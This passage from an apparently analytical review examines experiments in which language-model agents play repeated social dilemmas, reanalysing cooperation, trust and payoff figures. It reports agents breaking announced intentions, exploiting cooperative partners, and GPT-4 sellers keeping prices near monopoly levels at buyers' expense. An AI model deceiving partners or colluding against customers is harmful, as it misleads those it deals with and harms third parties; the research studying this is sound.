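| One Llama, announcing last | Four Claude | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | 1% |
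| Two Llama | Three Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 | 58% | 4% |
| One GPT, announcing first | Four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66% | 97% |
| One GPT, announcing last | Four Llama | 6.31 | 1.82 | 0% | 90% |
| Two GPT | Three Llama | 5.12 | 0.79 | 0% | 87% |
| One Claude, announcing first | Four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11% | 92% |
| One Claude, announcing last | Four Llama | 5.54 | 1.98 | 12% | 83% |
| Two Claude | Three Llama | 4.33 | 1.24 | 11% | 72% |

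Shi and colleagues report that the gaps appear in the first round and persist through the tenth. However, they give round-by-round payoffs only for single-model groups, and their figures for mixed groups are averages over the whole match. Those averages don't show whether behaviour changed between rounds. An agent that ordered the cheap dish in only the first three rounds would also have a share of about 30%. In all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish in 96% of first-round decisions. Its average among GPT agents was much lower, so either the announcements changed its behaviour from the start or it ordered the cheap dish less often as the match went on, in which case the gap would have narrowed.

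Even if the gap held steady, that would not show why Llama kept losing, because the prompts did not mention any future rounds in which a different response might benefit it.

### The result that runs the other way

In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. For this to happen, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. In a group made up only of GPT agents, they never ordered it in 1,000 decisions.

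GPT's behaviour may really depend this much on the other agents in its group. Another row of the table supports this, since a lone GPT agent that announced first among four Llama agents ordered the cheap dish in about two thirds of rounds.

The other possibility is that some results are listed under the wrong model. In several other games, the payoff gap also changes sign when a second minority agent joins. The printed deception rates for the El Farol Bar nearly swap. With one GPT agent among Llama agents, GPT's rate is 44% and Llama's is 98%, but with two GPT agents, the rates are 93% and 43%. Shi and colleagues do not comment on these reversals.

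Llama usually lost out when models mixed in this game, earning less than its partners in eleven of the twelve groups. The claim needs narrowing whether the one exception is genuine or an error. If it is genuine, knowing which two models are in a group is not enough to predict which will lose, because adding one more Llama agent turned a loss into a large gain. If it is an error, the other figures for groups with two minority agents need checking.

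The size of the gaps in other games is also unclear. Shi and colleagues write that the El Farol gaps are below 0.40, but their table shows a lone Claude agent earning 8.51 more than the four Llama agents it played with. The abstract on the conference page gives a maximum of 5.00 for the whole study. The El Farol gap is not exploitation in any case, because the Llama agents nearly always stayed home, which earns zero whether or not someone else goes out, so Claude's gain didn't reduce their payoffs.

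### Did Llama trust the announcements?

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch in how the models treat announcements. They argue that Llama takes an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

GPT's and Claude's deception rates fit poorly with the idea that Llama followed their announcements. When GPT or Claude agents sat with a lone Llama agent that announced first, they almost always ordered the expensive dish, so a false announcement from them meant they had announced the cheap one. GPT's deception rate in these groups was 79% and Claude's was 14%. If Llama had been following announcements, it should have ordered the cheap dish far more often among GPT agents than among Claude agents, but it did so in 31% of rounds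 with GPT and 52% with Claude.

Llama lost more when it announced last, even though it had heard the others' announcements first. But every agent sees all five announcements before it orders, so the announcement order affects only what an agent knows when it makes its own announcement.

A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish anyway and partly adjusts to the rest of its group. It ordered the cheap dish 99% of the time in all-Llama groups, 72% to 97% of the time as the majority in a mixed group, and 31% to 58% of the time as the minority. The averages don't show whether it was responding to the announcements or to earlier rounds.

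### Honest defection

Five Claude agents playing the Diner's Dilemma seem at first to have learned to cooperate. In round one, every agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In round two, the agents broke 6% of their announcements, and in later rounds they broke between 12% and 28%. Trust scores also rose.

But the average payoff stayed at the mutual-defection value of 2.00 in every round except the second, when it was 2.01. The spread of the payoffs is consistent with a single order of the cheap dish in 1,000 decisions, which gave the diner who placed it a payoff of −1.80 and the other four 3.20 each. (The paper's list of payoffs swaps these two figures.) Claude learned to announce that it would order the expensive dish before ordering it.

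Five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements but still earned 2.99, almost the full cooperative payoff, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. GPT broke 96.7% of its announcements, but it announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned exactly 2.00 in every round.

Trust also rose with honesty. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents and announced first, the Claude agents' average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first half of the match to 4.06 in the second, although everyone earned 2.00. A researcher who tracked only broken promises or trust would have concluded that relations among these agents were improving.

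### Three directions in one game

Change within a match is easier to see in Public Goods, because the average payoff shows how much the agents contributed. The pool grows by half, so a group's average payoff is 5 plus half its average contribution, ranging from 5.00 when nobody contributes to 7.50 when everyone contributes all five tokens.

| Five agents of one model | Broken announcements, rounds 1 and 10 | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 5 | Payoff, round 10 | Tokens given, rounds 1 and 10 |
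|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100%, 8% | 5.00 | 5.64 | 6.07 | 0.0, 2.1 |
| GPT | 97%, 5% | 5.12 | 5.10 | 5.03 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Llama | 89%, 90% | 5.99 | 5.29 | 5.21 | 2.0, 0.4 |

Claude started with no contributions and ended at about two tokens per agent. Llama started at two tokens and had cut most of its contributions by the end. GPT rose to one token in round two and then fell almost to zero. Claude and GPT became honest at about the same pace, but Claude announced contributions and then made them, while GPT mostly announced that it would give nothing.

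Claude's payoff was also still rising over the last three rounds, from 5.95 to 6.00 to 6.07, so ten rounds were too few to show where it would have settled.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the agents responded much faster after a shared loss. Nobody volunteered in the first round of any of the 20 Claude matches or the 20 Llama matches, so every agent lost 5. In the second round, the average payoff was −0.52 for Claude and 0.07 for Llama, against a best possible average of 0.80. Llama's average stayed close to zero from then on, while Claude's rose and fell and was back down at −2.21 in round six.

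GPT's volunteers instead became less reliable, and its share of broken announcements rose from 10% to 33%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as GPT learning to free-ride on the other agents' willingness to volunteer. If so, all five agents were learning to free-ride at once, which would explain why their average payoff fell from −0.12 to −1.53.

In the El Farol Bar game, five Llama agents hardly changed their behavior. They kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. In 1,000 decisions, an agent went only once, earning 10 while everyone at home earned nothing. Any one of them could have earned 10 in almost any round by going alone, and after each round they all saw that the bar had been empty. The agents clearly failed to find a better reply, and concern about retaliation or the end of the match cannot explain this failure.

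### GPT-4 after a single defection

In an earlier experiment on how a model responds to one betrayal, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round matches against each other and against simple programs. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the current round, so the end was known. In their prisoner's dilemma, T is 10, R is 8, P is 5 and S is 0.

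One of the programs defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one and then defected for the rest of the match. It finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If it had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. GPT-4 behaved the same way under most changes to the wording, the labels and the units of payment, and in longer matches.

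Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving, but defecting was also GPT-4's best reply, because the program would have kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had evidence of this by round five, since it had defected three times without retaliation. An agent that quickly learned this and exploited it would have made the same moves.

GPT-4's other matches suggest that learning the best reply does not explain this play. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80, although constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated throughout against a copy of itself, including in the last round, when a defection could not have been punished. Grim trigger would produce both results. In further tests, GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round.

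However, the prompt could easily change this behaviour. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after its partner defected. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate otherwise, it defected in every round.

Another of their games shows that a model can detect a pattern without acting on it. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they choose the same one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted correctly from round five onwards. When they had it make this prediction before each choice, it also began to alternate from round five.

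### A tournament against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested unnamed language models against 240 strategies from the research literature, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of 20 rounds. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better.

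Singh and colleagues also switched strategies mid-match. By their measure, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and human players took 5.4. If that is right, ten rounds should be enough for a model to detect that a partner is exploiting it.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Only ten people took part, and the model adapted faster than they did according to the table and abstract, but slower according to the introduction. The payoffs in the table are also hard to believe. It lists an average of 4.25 points a round for an agent that cooperates in 81% of rounds, but such an agent cannot average more than about 3.4 in this game.

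It is also doubtful whether "adapting" here means finding a better reply. When a cooperative partner switched to permanent defection, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The best reply to a permanent defector is to stop cooperating. Singh and colleagues describe the recovery as a return to a balanced response, but each time a model cooperates with that partner, it scores one point less than if it had defected, and the defector scores four more.

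Players can also succeed in the tournament by exploiting others. Singh and colleagues count wins and score differences, both of which grew as matches went on. Tit-for-tat never outscores a partner, so a player that keeps winning is taking more than it gives. They conclude that current models often favour "exploitative adjustments over sustained mutual benefit", whereas people cooperated more over the long run.

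### Learning or fixed dispositions?

Ten moves are often too few to identify the strategy that produced them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares ten-round records with four standard strategies and finds that several of these strategies routinely prescribe the same moves. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

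The models' behaviour varied with the game and the partner, which does not fit the idea that each model has a fixed character. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke 62% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT ordered no cheap dishes with other GPT agents and many with Llama agents. Shi and colleagues note that in *CoopEval*, too, the cooperation that repetition brings deteriorates when co-players vary. But behaviour that depends on the game and the partner could still come from a fixed rule. Shi and colleagues themselves allow that the rapid moves towards honesty could reflect heuristics that depend on the prompt. Running the same matches without the trust notes would help to settle this, because any change that remained could not be a response to earlier rounds.

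The best evidence of learning in the strict sense, where play moves towards a better reply to a particular partner, comes from longer matches. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran 250 prisoner's dilemma matches of 30 rounds between a small reasoning model (a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) and five fixed strategies. The model saw the last ten rounds, and its prompt gave a 70% chance that the match would continue. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which strategy the model attributed to its partner and how likely the model was to defect.

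Against a partner that always cooperated, the model defected with probability 0.60 in the first ten rounds, 0.92 in the next ten and 0.98 in the last ten. The model was learning that it could exploit its partner, and the probability it assigned to the correct strategy rose from 0.65 to 1.0 over the same period.

Against tit-for-tat, the model's defection rate rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and it became less likely to identify its partner correctly. Once both sides had been defecting for a while, tit-for-tat looked just like a partner that always defects, and the model increasingly mistook it for one. This mistake lowered the model's expected score. With a 70% chance of another round, a player who returns to cooperation after mutual defection can expect 7 points against tit-for-tat over the rest of the match, compared with about 3.3 for a player who keeps defecting.

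In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that the model ended with the wrong identification, it had settled on the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also find that the model expressed doubt less often as a match went on, whether or not it was right.

The measured cooperation rate can depend heavily on when an experiment stops. In one of their matches, the model faced a partner that always cooperated. It cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every round from the eighth on. If the match had ended after ten rounds, the model's cooperation rate would have been 70%.

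## Does a longer match, or a longer memory, bring cooperation?

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in most settings, agents that could see more of the past cooperated less. Their matches ran for up to 500 rounds, and the longer ones left much more time to recover from a bad start than ten rounds do.

### Five hundred rounds, with up to 80 visible

The experiment used seven open-weight models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. All agents in a match ran on the same model. Before each move, an agent saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds and wrote out its reasoning. It was instructed to maximise its total long-run payoff and told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The experiment ran three matches for every combination of model, game and history length,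 756 in total.

Liu and colleagues write that matches continued after each round with 99% probability, up to a cap of 500 rounds, but apparently every match ran to the cap. They count 378,000 pieces of written reasoning, which is exactly 500 per match, and one of their printed excerpts comes from round 500. If each round had a 1% chance of being the last, a match would average about 100 rounds, and only about one in 150 would reach round 500.

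The cap gave no agent a reason to defect near the end, because the agents did not know about it. At every point they had reason to expect about 99 more rounds. The thresholds worked out earlier for these games lie between 0.25 and 0.63, far below the continuation probability of 0.99, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium throughout.

Agents that saw no history defected most of the time in most settings. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, as theory would suggest, since an agent cannot reciprocate moves it cannot see. Liu and colleagues count 18 of 28 combinations of model and game in which longer histories then lowered cooperation. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or more. The table gives cooperation rates for some combinations from both groups.

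| Model and game | No rounds visible | 2 visible | 10 visible | 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
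| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

The split into 18 and 10 is slightly too simple. Qwen's trust game is among the 10, but its cooperation rate dipped to 90% with ten rounds visible before returning to 98%. Among the 18, three of Mistral's settings lost fewer than 12 percentage points between two and 80 visible rounds. The other 15 lost more than 20, so the main finding stands. The same model's cooperation could hold up in one game and collapse in another, as GPT-OSS-120B's did.

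In one of the largest declines, Qwen's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma fell by 81 points, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Players in this game claim between 2 and 5, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Two agents that both claim 4 earn 4 each, twice what mutual defection pays, so Qwen's agents probably settled on claiming 4, one step below full cooperation.

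### Mutual defection between copies

Each agent in these matches played against copies of itself, so a falling cooperation rate mostly means that all of them defected rather than that one exploited the rest. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs support this. The reported averages fit a scoring system in which mutual cooperation earns each agent 200 points and every other outcome averages 100. Under that system, when 80 rounds were visible, both GPT-OSS-20B agents defected in about 73% of rounds and only one defected in about 14%.

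That scoring doesn't match the printed rules, under which a lone defector earns 300 and its partner 0, an average of 150 rather than 100. Either the reported payoffs contain an error or the agents played a different game from the one described. If a lone defector earned less than 300, defection was less tempting than it appears, and the near-perfect cooperation of five models in this game would mean less.

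In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the agents in a match different memories, and the agent with the shorter memory did lose out. A GPT-OSS-20B agent that remembered two rounds played public goods with two copies that remembered 80. The short-memory agent contributed in 37.7% of rounds and the other two in 5.0%. Each player starts a round with 1 point, and every contributed point returns half a point to each of the three. The short-memory agent therefore averaged about 0.86 points a round and its partners 1.19, whereas all three would have earned 1 if nobody had ever contributed.

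### How one defection could spread

Liu and colleagues propose that cooperation starts to break down with a stray defection. The models choose their moves with some randomness, so eventually one defects and its partner retaliates. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, this exchange drops out after two rounds without a defection. If it shows the last 80, the exchange stays for 80 rounds, and each further retaliation adds to the record. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so a prompt full of defections makes another more likely.

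The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they cooperated or defected. With two rounds visible, the model Gemma-3-12B switched back to cooperation in the trust game to break up a run of defections. In round 256, with 80 rounds visible, it called its partner's defection unwavering and kept defecting in return. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 rounds of public goods visible, decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed in the same round. If all three agents adopt that rule once contributions have stopped, none will contribute again.

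The agents gave up a large potential gain by waiting to cooperate. Under the printed rules of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates after a run of mutual defection loses 100 points if its partner defects once more. If the partner then cooperates for good, the agent gains 100 points in every later round, and it can expect 99 of those. With that many rounds expected, trying to cooperate is worthwhile even if the partner has only a 1% or 2% chance of responding.

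### Three tests of the explanation

In the first test, agents in the trust game still saw a history of 80 rounds, but the first 78 were invented rounds of mutual cooperation and only the last two were real.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
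| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

The prompt was as long as before, so length alone cannot explain the decline. However, every model cooperated more with the invented history than with a real history of only two rounds. The invented history removed old defections, but it also gave the agents a cooperative past to continue, which would raise cooperation even if the old defections had not lowered it. A variant in the traveler's dilemma that mixed in some invented rounds of mutual defection helps to separate these two effects. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 42% with the purely cooperative history and 3% with the mixed one, though Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 100% with both.

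For the second test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, selected for the reasoning and not for the move that followed. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model cooperated in 99.9% of public goods rounds, up from 50.3%, and it improved as much or more in two games it had not trained on. In the trust game, its cooperation rate rose from 34.8% to 100%.

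This evidence is weaker than it seems. Of the reasoning selected for its forward-looking style, 98% ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. In the trust game, the training also raised cooperation from 37.8% to 92.1% when only two rounds were visible and there was little history to overcome. A match against a permanent defector would show whether the model had learned to think ahead or to cooperate regardless, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

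The third test removed the written reasoning, so agents gave only their moves. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 settings, lower in four and unchanged in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game was 100% without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But Gemma never contributed to the public good without reasoning and contributed 53% of the time with it. The decline does not require written reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 90.6% to 1.6% without any.

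Together, the tests provide good evidence that what the record contains affects cooperation. They provide less evidence about whether a single stray defection usually starts the decline, because none of them inserts one into an otherwise cooperative match.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Perfect cooperation between copies does not show that they are reciprocating, because two agents that cooperate whatever happens would also score 100%. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw no history and wrote no reasoning, so it could not have been responding to the other player's earlier moves.

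*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the collective-risk dilemma, a game about preventing a shared disaster such as climate change, to expose this kind of cooperation. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds, and everyone sees all past contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

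If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − *p*). A group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and by just reaching the target when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0, contributing only lowers a player's payoff.

In groups of identical agents, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Extreme caution could explain this, even at a risk of only 10%. But four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which neither caution nor concern for the group can explain.

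Huynh and colleagues also placed single agents with five scripted partners that always gave 0 or always gave 4. The group could not reach the target in the first case and was certain to reach it in the second, so the agent's best choice in both was to give nothing. The table shows the average number of units an agent gave over the ten rounds.

| Model | With copies, no risk | With partners that give nothing | With partners that give 4 |
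|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the models did react to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. An agent may also contribute early to find out how its partners will respond. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing once it could no longer change the outcome.

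Qwen gave more when its partners gave nothing than when they were generous. The exploitation continued through ten rounds in which its partners gave nothing. Qwen put 30 units into the pool, 12 of them after the target was already out of reach. If the disaster did not strike, it kept 10 units and each of its partners kept 40.

The standard prompt never stated the player's goal, which may be part of the problem. When Huynh and colleagues used more neutral wording and added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. At 10% risk, both still gave about 20 units. But when asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, both models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. Like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, they did not use the relevant information they had when choosing how to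 play.

An agent that always cooperates does well against copies of itself, but unlike tit-for-tat, it gives a partner no reason to cooperate in return. If the partner exploits it, the agent would lose more in a longer match.

### Sellers that keep prices high

In repeated pricing, agents have held back from undercutting each other for much longer, at their customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They told both agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning an end to the game, suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself.

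The market has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In a single period, the competitive price is 1.47, which earns each seller about 22. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both products would choose, each earns about 34. Under the study's demand formula, a seller that undercuts a competitor charging 1.92 can earn about 41 and leave the competitor with about 20. With T, R, P and S at about 41, 34, 22 and 20, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at any δ above roughly 0.4.

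Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. The first reminded agents that lower prices sell more. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and each seller earned about 29. The second repeated the importance of profit, and prices were even higher, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues reran the second prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79. Sellers that learn by trial and error can also reach prices this high, but they need far longer training.

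This is a success by the measures used for other games, because the sellers' joint payoff is high, but those measures leave out the buyers. At the monopoly price, buyers pay about 30% more than at the competitive price, and each seller sells about 37 units instead of 47.

It is less clear that fear of retaliation keeps the prices up. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. But on their own, the agents wrote about price wars in only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences.

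The actual retaliation was mild. Even under the prompt that led to higher prices, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period. The same estimates imply that if the first seller kept its price down, the other's would eventually fall by about 0.02. Retaliation this small is hardly a deterrent, and a seller could profit by ignoring it. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one with the reminder about lower prices was still charging less and earning more in the last 50 periods, after hundreds of periods of play. Both earned more than they would have under competition, so the outcome resembles the unequal but mutually profitable arrangements that the folk theorem allows.

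### Drift or early accidents?

None of these experiments varied the length of the match. The pricing runs all had 300 periods and the collective-risk games ten rounds, while Liu and colleagues changed only how much of a match the agents could see. Their payoff tables still give some evidence about the effect of further rounds, because they report both a plain average over the match and a discounted average, which raises the weight on the first 100 rounds from 20% to 64%. If the discounted average is higher than the plain one, payoffs fell as the match went on.

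With 80 rounds visible, the discounted average payoff was higher than the plain average in 15 of the 18 settings where longer histories reduced cooperation, although some differences were tiny. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, the discounted average was 134 and the plain average 114. If its payoff was roughly constant within the first 100 rounds and again within the other 400, it averaged about 152 in the first part and 104 in the second. The payoff for mutual defection is 100. With only two rounds visible, the two averages were 193 and 189, so playing 500 rounds did little harm when the agents could not see far back.

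The spread between matches helps to distinguish a steady drift from early accidents that become permanent. If early accidents decided the outcome, some matches should have ended in lasting cooperation and others in lasting defection. GPT-OSS-120B's results in the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds visible fit this pattern. Its cooperation averaged 34% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is consistent with one match of almost complete cooperation and two of almost none. But with 80 rounds visible, most matches went the same way, and the standard deviation was below 6 points in 14 of the 18 declining settings.

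Accidental defections could still be the cause. At least one is almost certain to happen in 500 rounds, and if a long record makes it hard to undo, nearly every match will end badly. Extra rounds would then reduce cooperation by giving agents more chances to fall into a state they can't leave. This is the most likely explanation for the models whose cooperation declined, but three matches per setting are too few to establish it.

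Payoffs can also rise during a match, as Gemma's did in the traveler's dilemma. With ten rounds visible, the same two-part calculation gives about 2.3 for the first 100 rounds and 4.3 for the rest, out of a possible 5. An experiment that ended after 100 rounds would have found the agents close to mutual defection and missed their recovery.

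## What do agents do when they know when the game ends?

People who know that a match has ten rounds rarely defect from the start, although backward induction implies they should. Most cooperate for a while and defect near the end. Language models vary much more. Some defect from the first round, some defect only in the last, and some cooperate even then, though no future cooperation is at stake.

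### People unravel slowly

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which more than 200 students each played 20 to 30 matches of known length. With practice, most players settled on a threshold rule. They cooperated with a cooperative partner up to a round they had chosen in advance, then defected whatever the partner did. Over further matches, the chosen round gradually moved earlier. Cooperation therefore unravelled as theory describes, but through experience rather than reasoning. The payoffs and other features of the game also strongly affected how much people cooperated at first. Backward induction cannot account for this effect because it predicts no cooperation in any of these games.

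If the trend in those matches continued, cooperation would eventually disappear, though slowly. Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) ran a longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection in a match came earlier over several days, then stopped shifting after about a week. Around 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators" who did not join the shift towards earlier defection. An experiment lasting only a few days would have shown the decline but not the levelling off.

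Knowing when the game ends may have little effect on people without practice in such games. Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment*, compared games with a known end, a hidden end, and a random end with either a high or a low probability of continuing. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although the termination rule could affect play near the end.

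### Twenty-five models and ten announced rounds

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a commons game, the Diner's Dilemma and El Farol Bar. The prompt included the total number of rounds (ten), the current round number and all earlier moves. Average cooperation across these ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in how well they coordinated or how competitively they bid.

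Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The table gives cooperation rates by round for eight models, then their rates after a partner cooperated and after it defected, averaged over all rounds.

| Model | Matches | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
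|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
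| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the tenth and last round of 41 out of 72 matches, one more than in the ninth round. Affonso estimates that people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of known last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 ninth rounds but in no tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

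Opus's 57% cooperation rate in the last round may mostly reflect retaliation rather than a weaker commitment to cooperate. Opus almost always cooperated with cooperators and defected on defectors. If it did the same in round ten, a rate of 57% would mean that about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. The last round would then have made no difference to how Opus played, and the other 43% would be mostly retaliation. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, which could confirm this.

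The last round also distorts the comparison of how the models reciprocate. Affonso calls the Gemini models grudge-holders, close to grim trigger, and most of the Claude models strict reciprocators, close to tit-for-tat. But Gemini 3 Pro differs from the Claude models most clearly in the final round, when it never cooperated. Its 77.5% includes that round. If about 60% of its partners had also cooperated in round nine, its rate over the earlier rounds would be about 86%, not far below the Claude models.

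Affonso likens Gemini's play to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a payoff maximiser imitates a reciprocator until late in the match. Gemini's play also fits a simpler rule of cooperating while the partner can still punish a defection and defecting once it no longer can. GPT-5 Nano's play is harder to interpret, because an agent would defect from round one whether it applied backward induction in full or ignored the future altogether. Only a match with a random end could distinguish these two explanations, and all of these matches had a known end.

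The models' cooperation rates are only partly comparable because the models faced different partners. The sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, five times in each combination. The nine frontier models, which include every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only fixed strategies, once each. As a result, the frontier models had more cooperative partners. Opus's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability in the Claude family, where Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of partner moves and kept its own rates of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds from round two onwards, instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68% of those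 rounds, so close to half of the gap may come from the partners. GPT-5 Nano would stay near zero with any partners.

The averages also combine games with different incentives. In the commons game and El Farol Bar, the best move depends on what the other players do, so rational play does not require defecting in the last round.

### Why cooperate in round ten?

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. Defecting in round ten, the last round, requires only the first step of backward induction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, stress that defection is the best move in that round whatever a player believes about its opponent.

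The argument that the models value fairness rests partly on their written reasoning, though a model can mention fairness without choosing because of it. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words of reasoning, compared with 1.4 times for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. The Claude models still referred to fairness in round ten.

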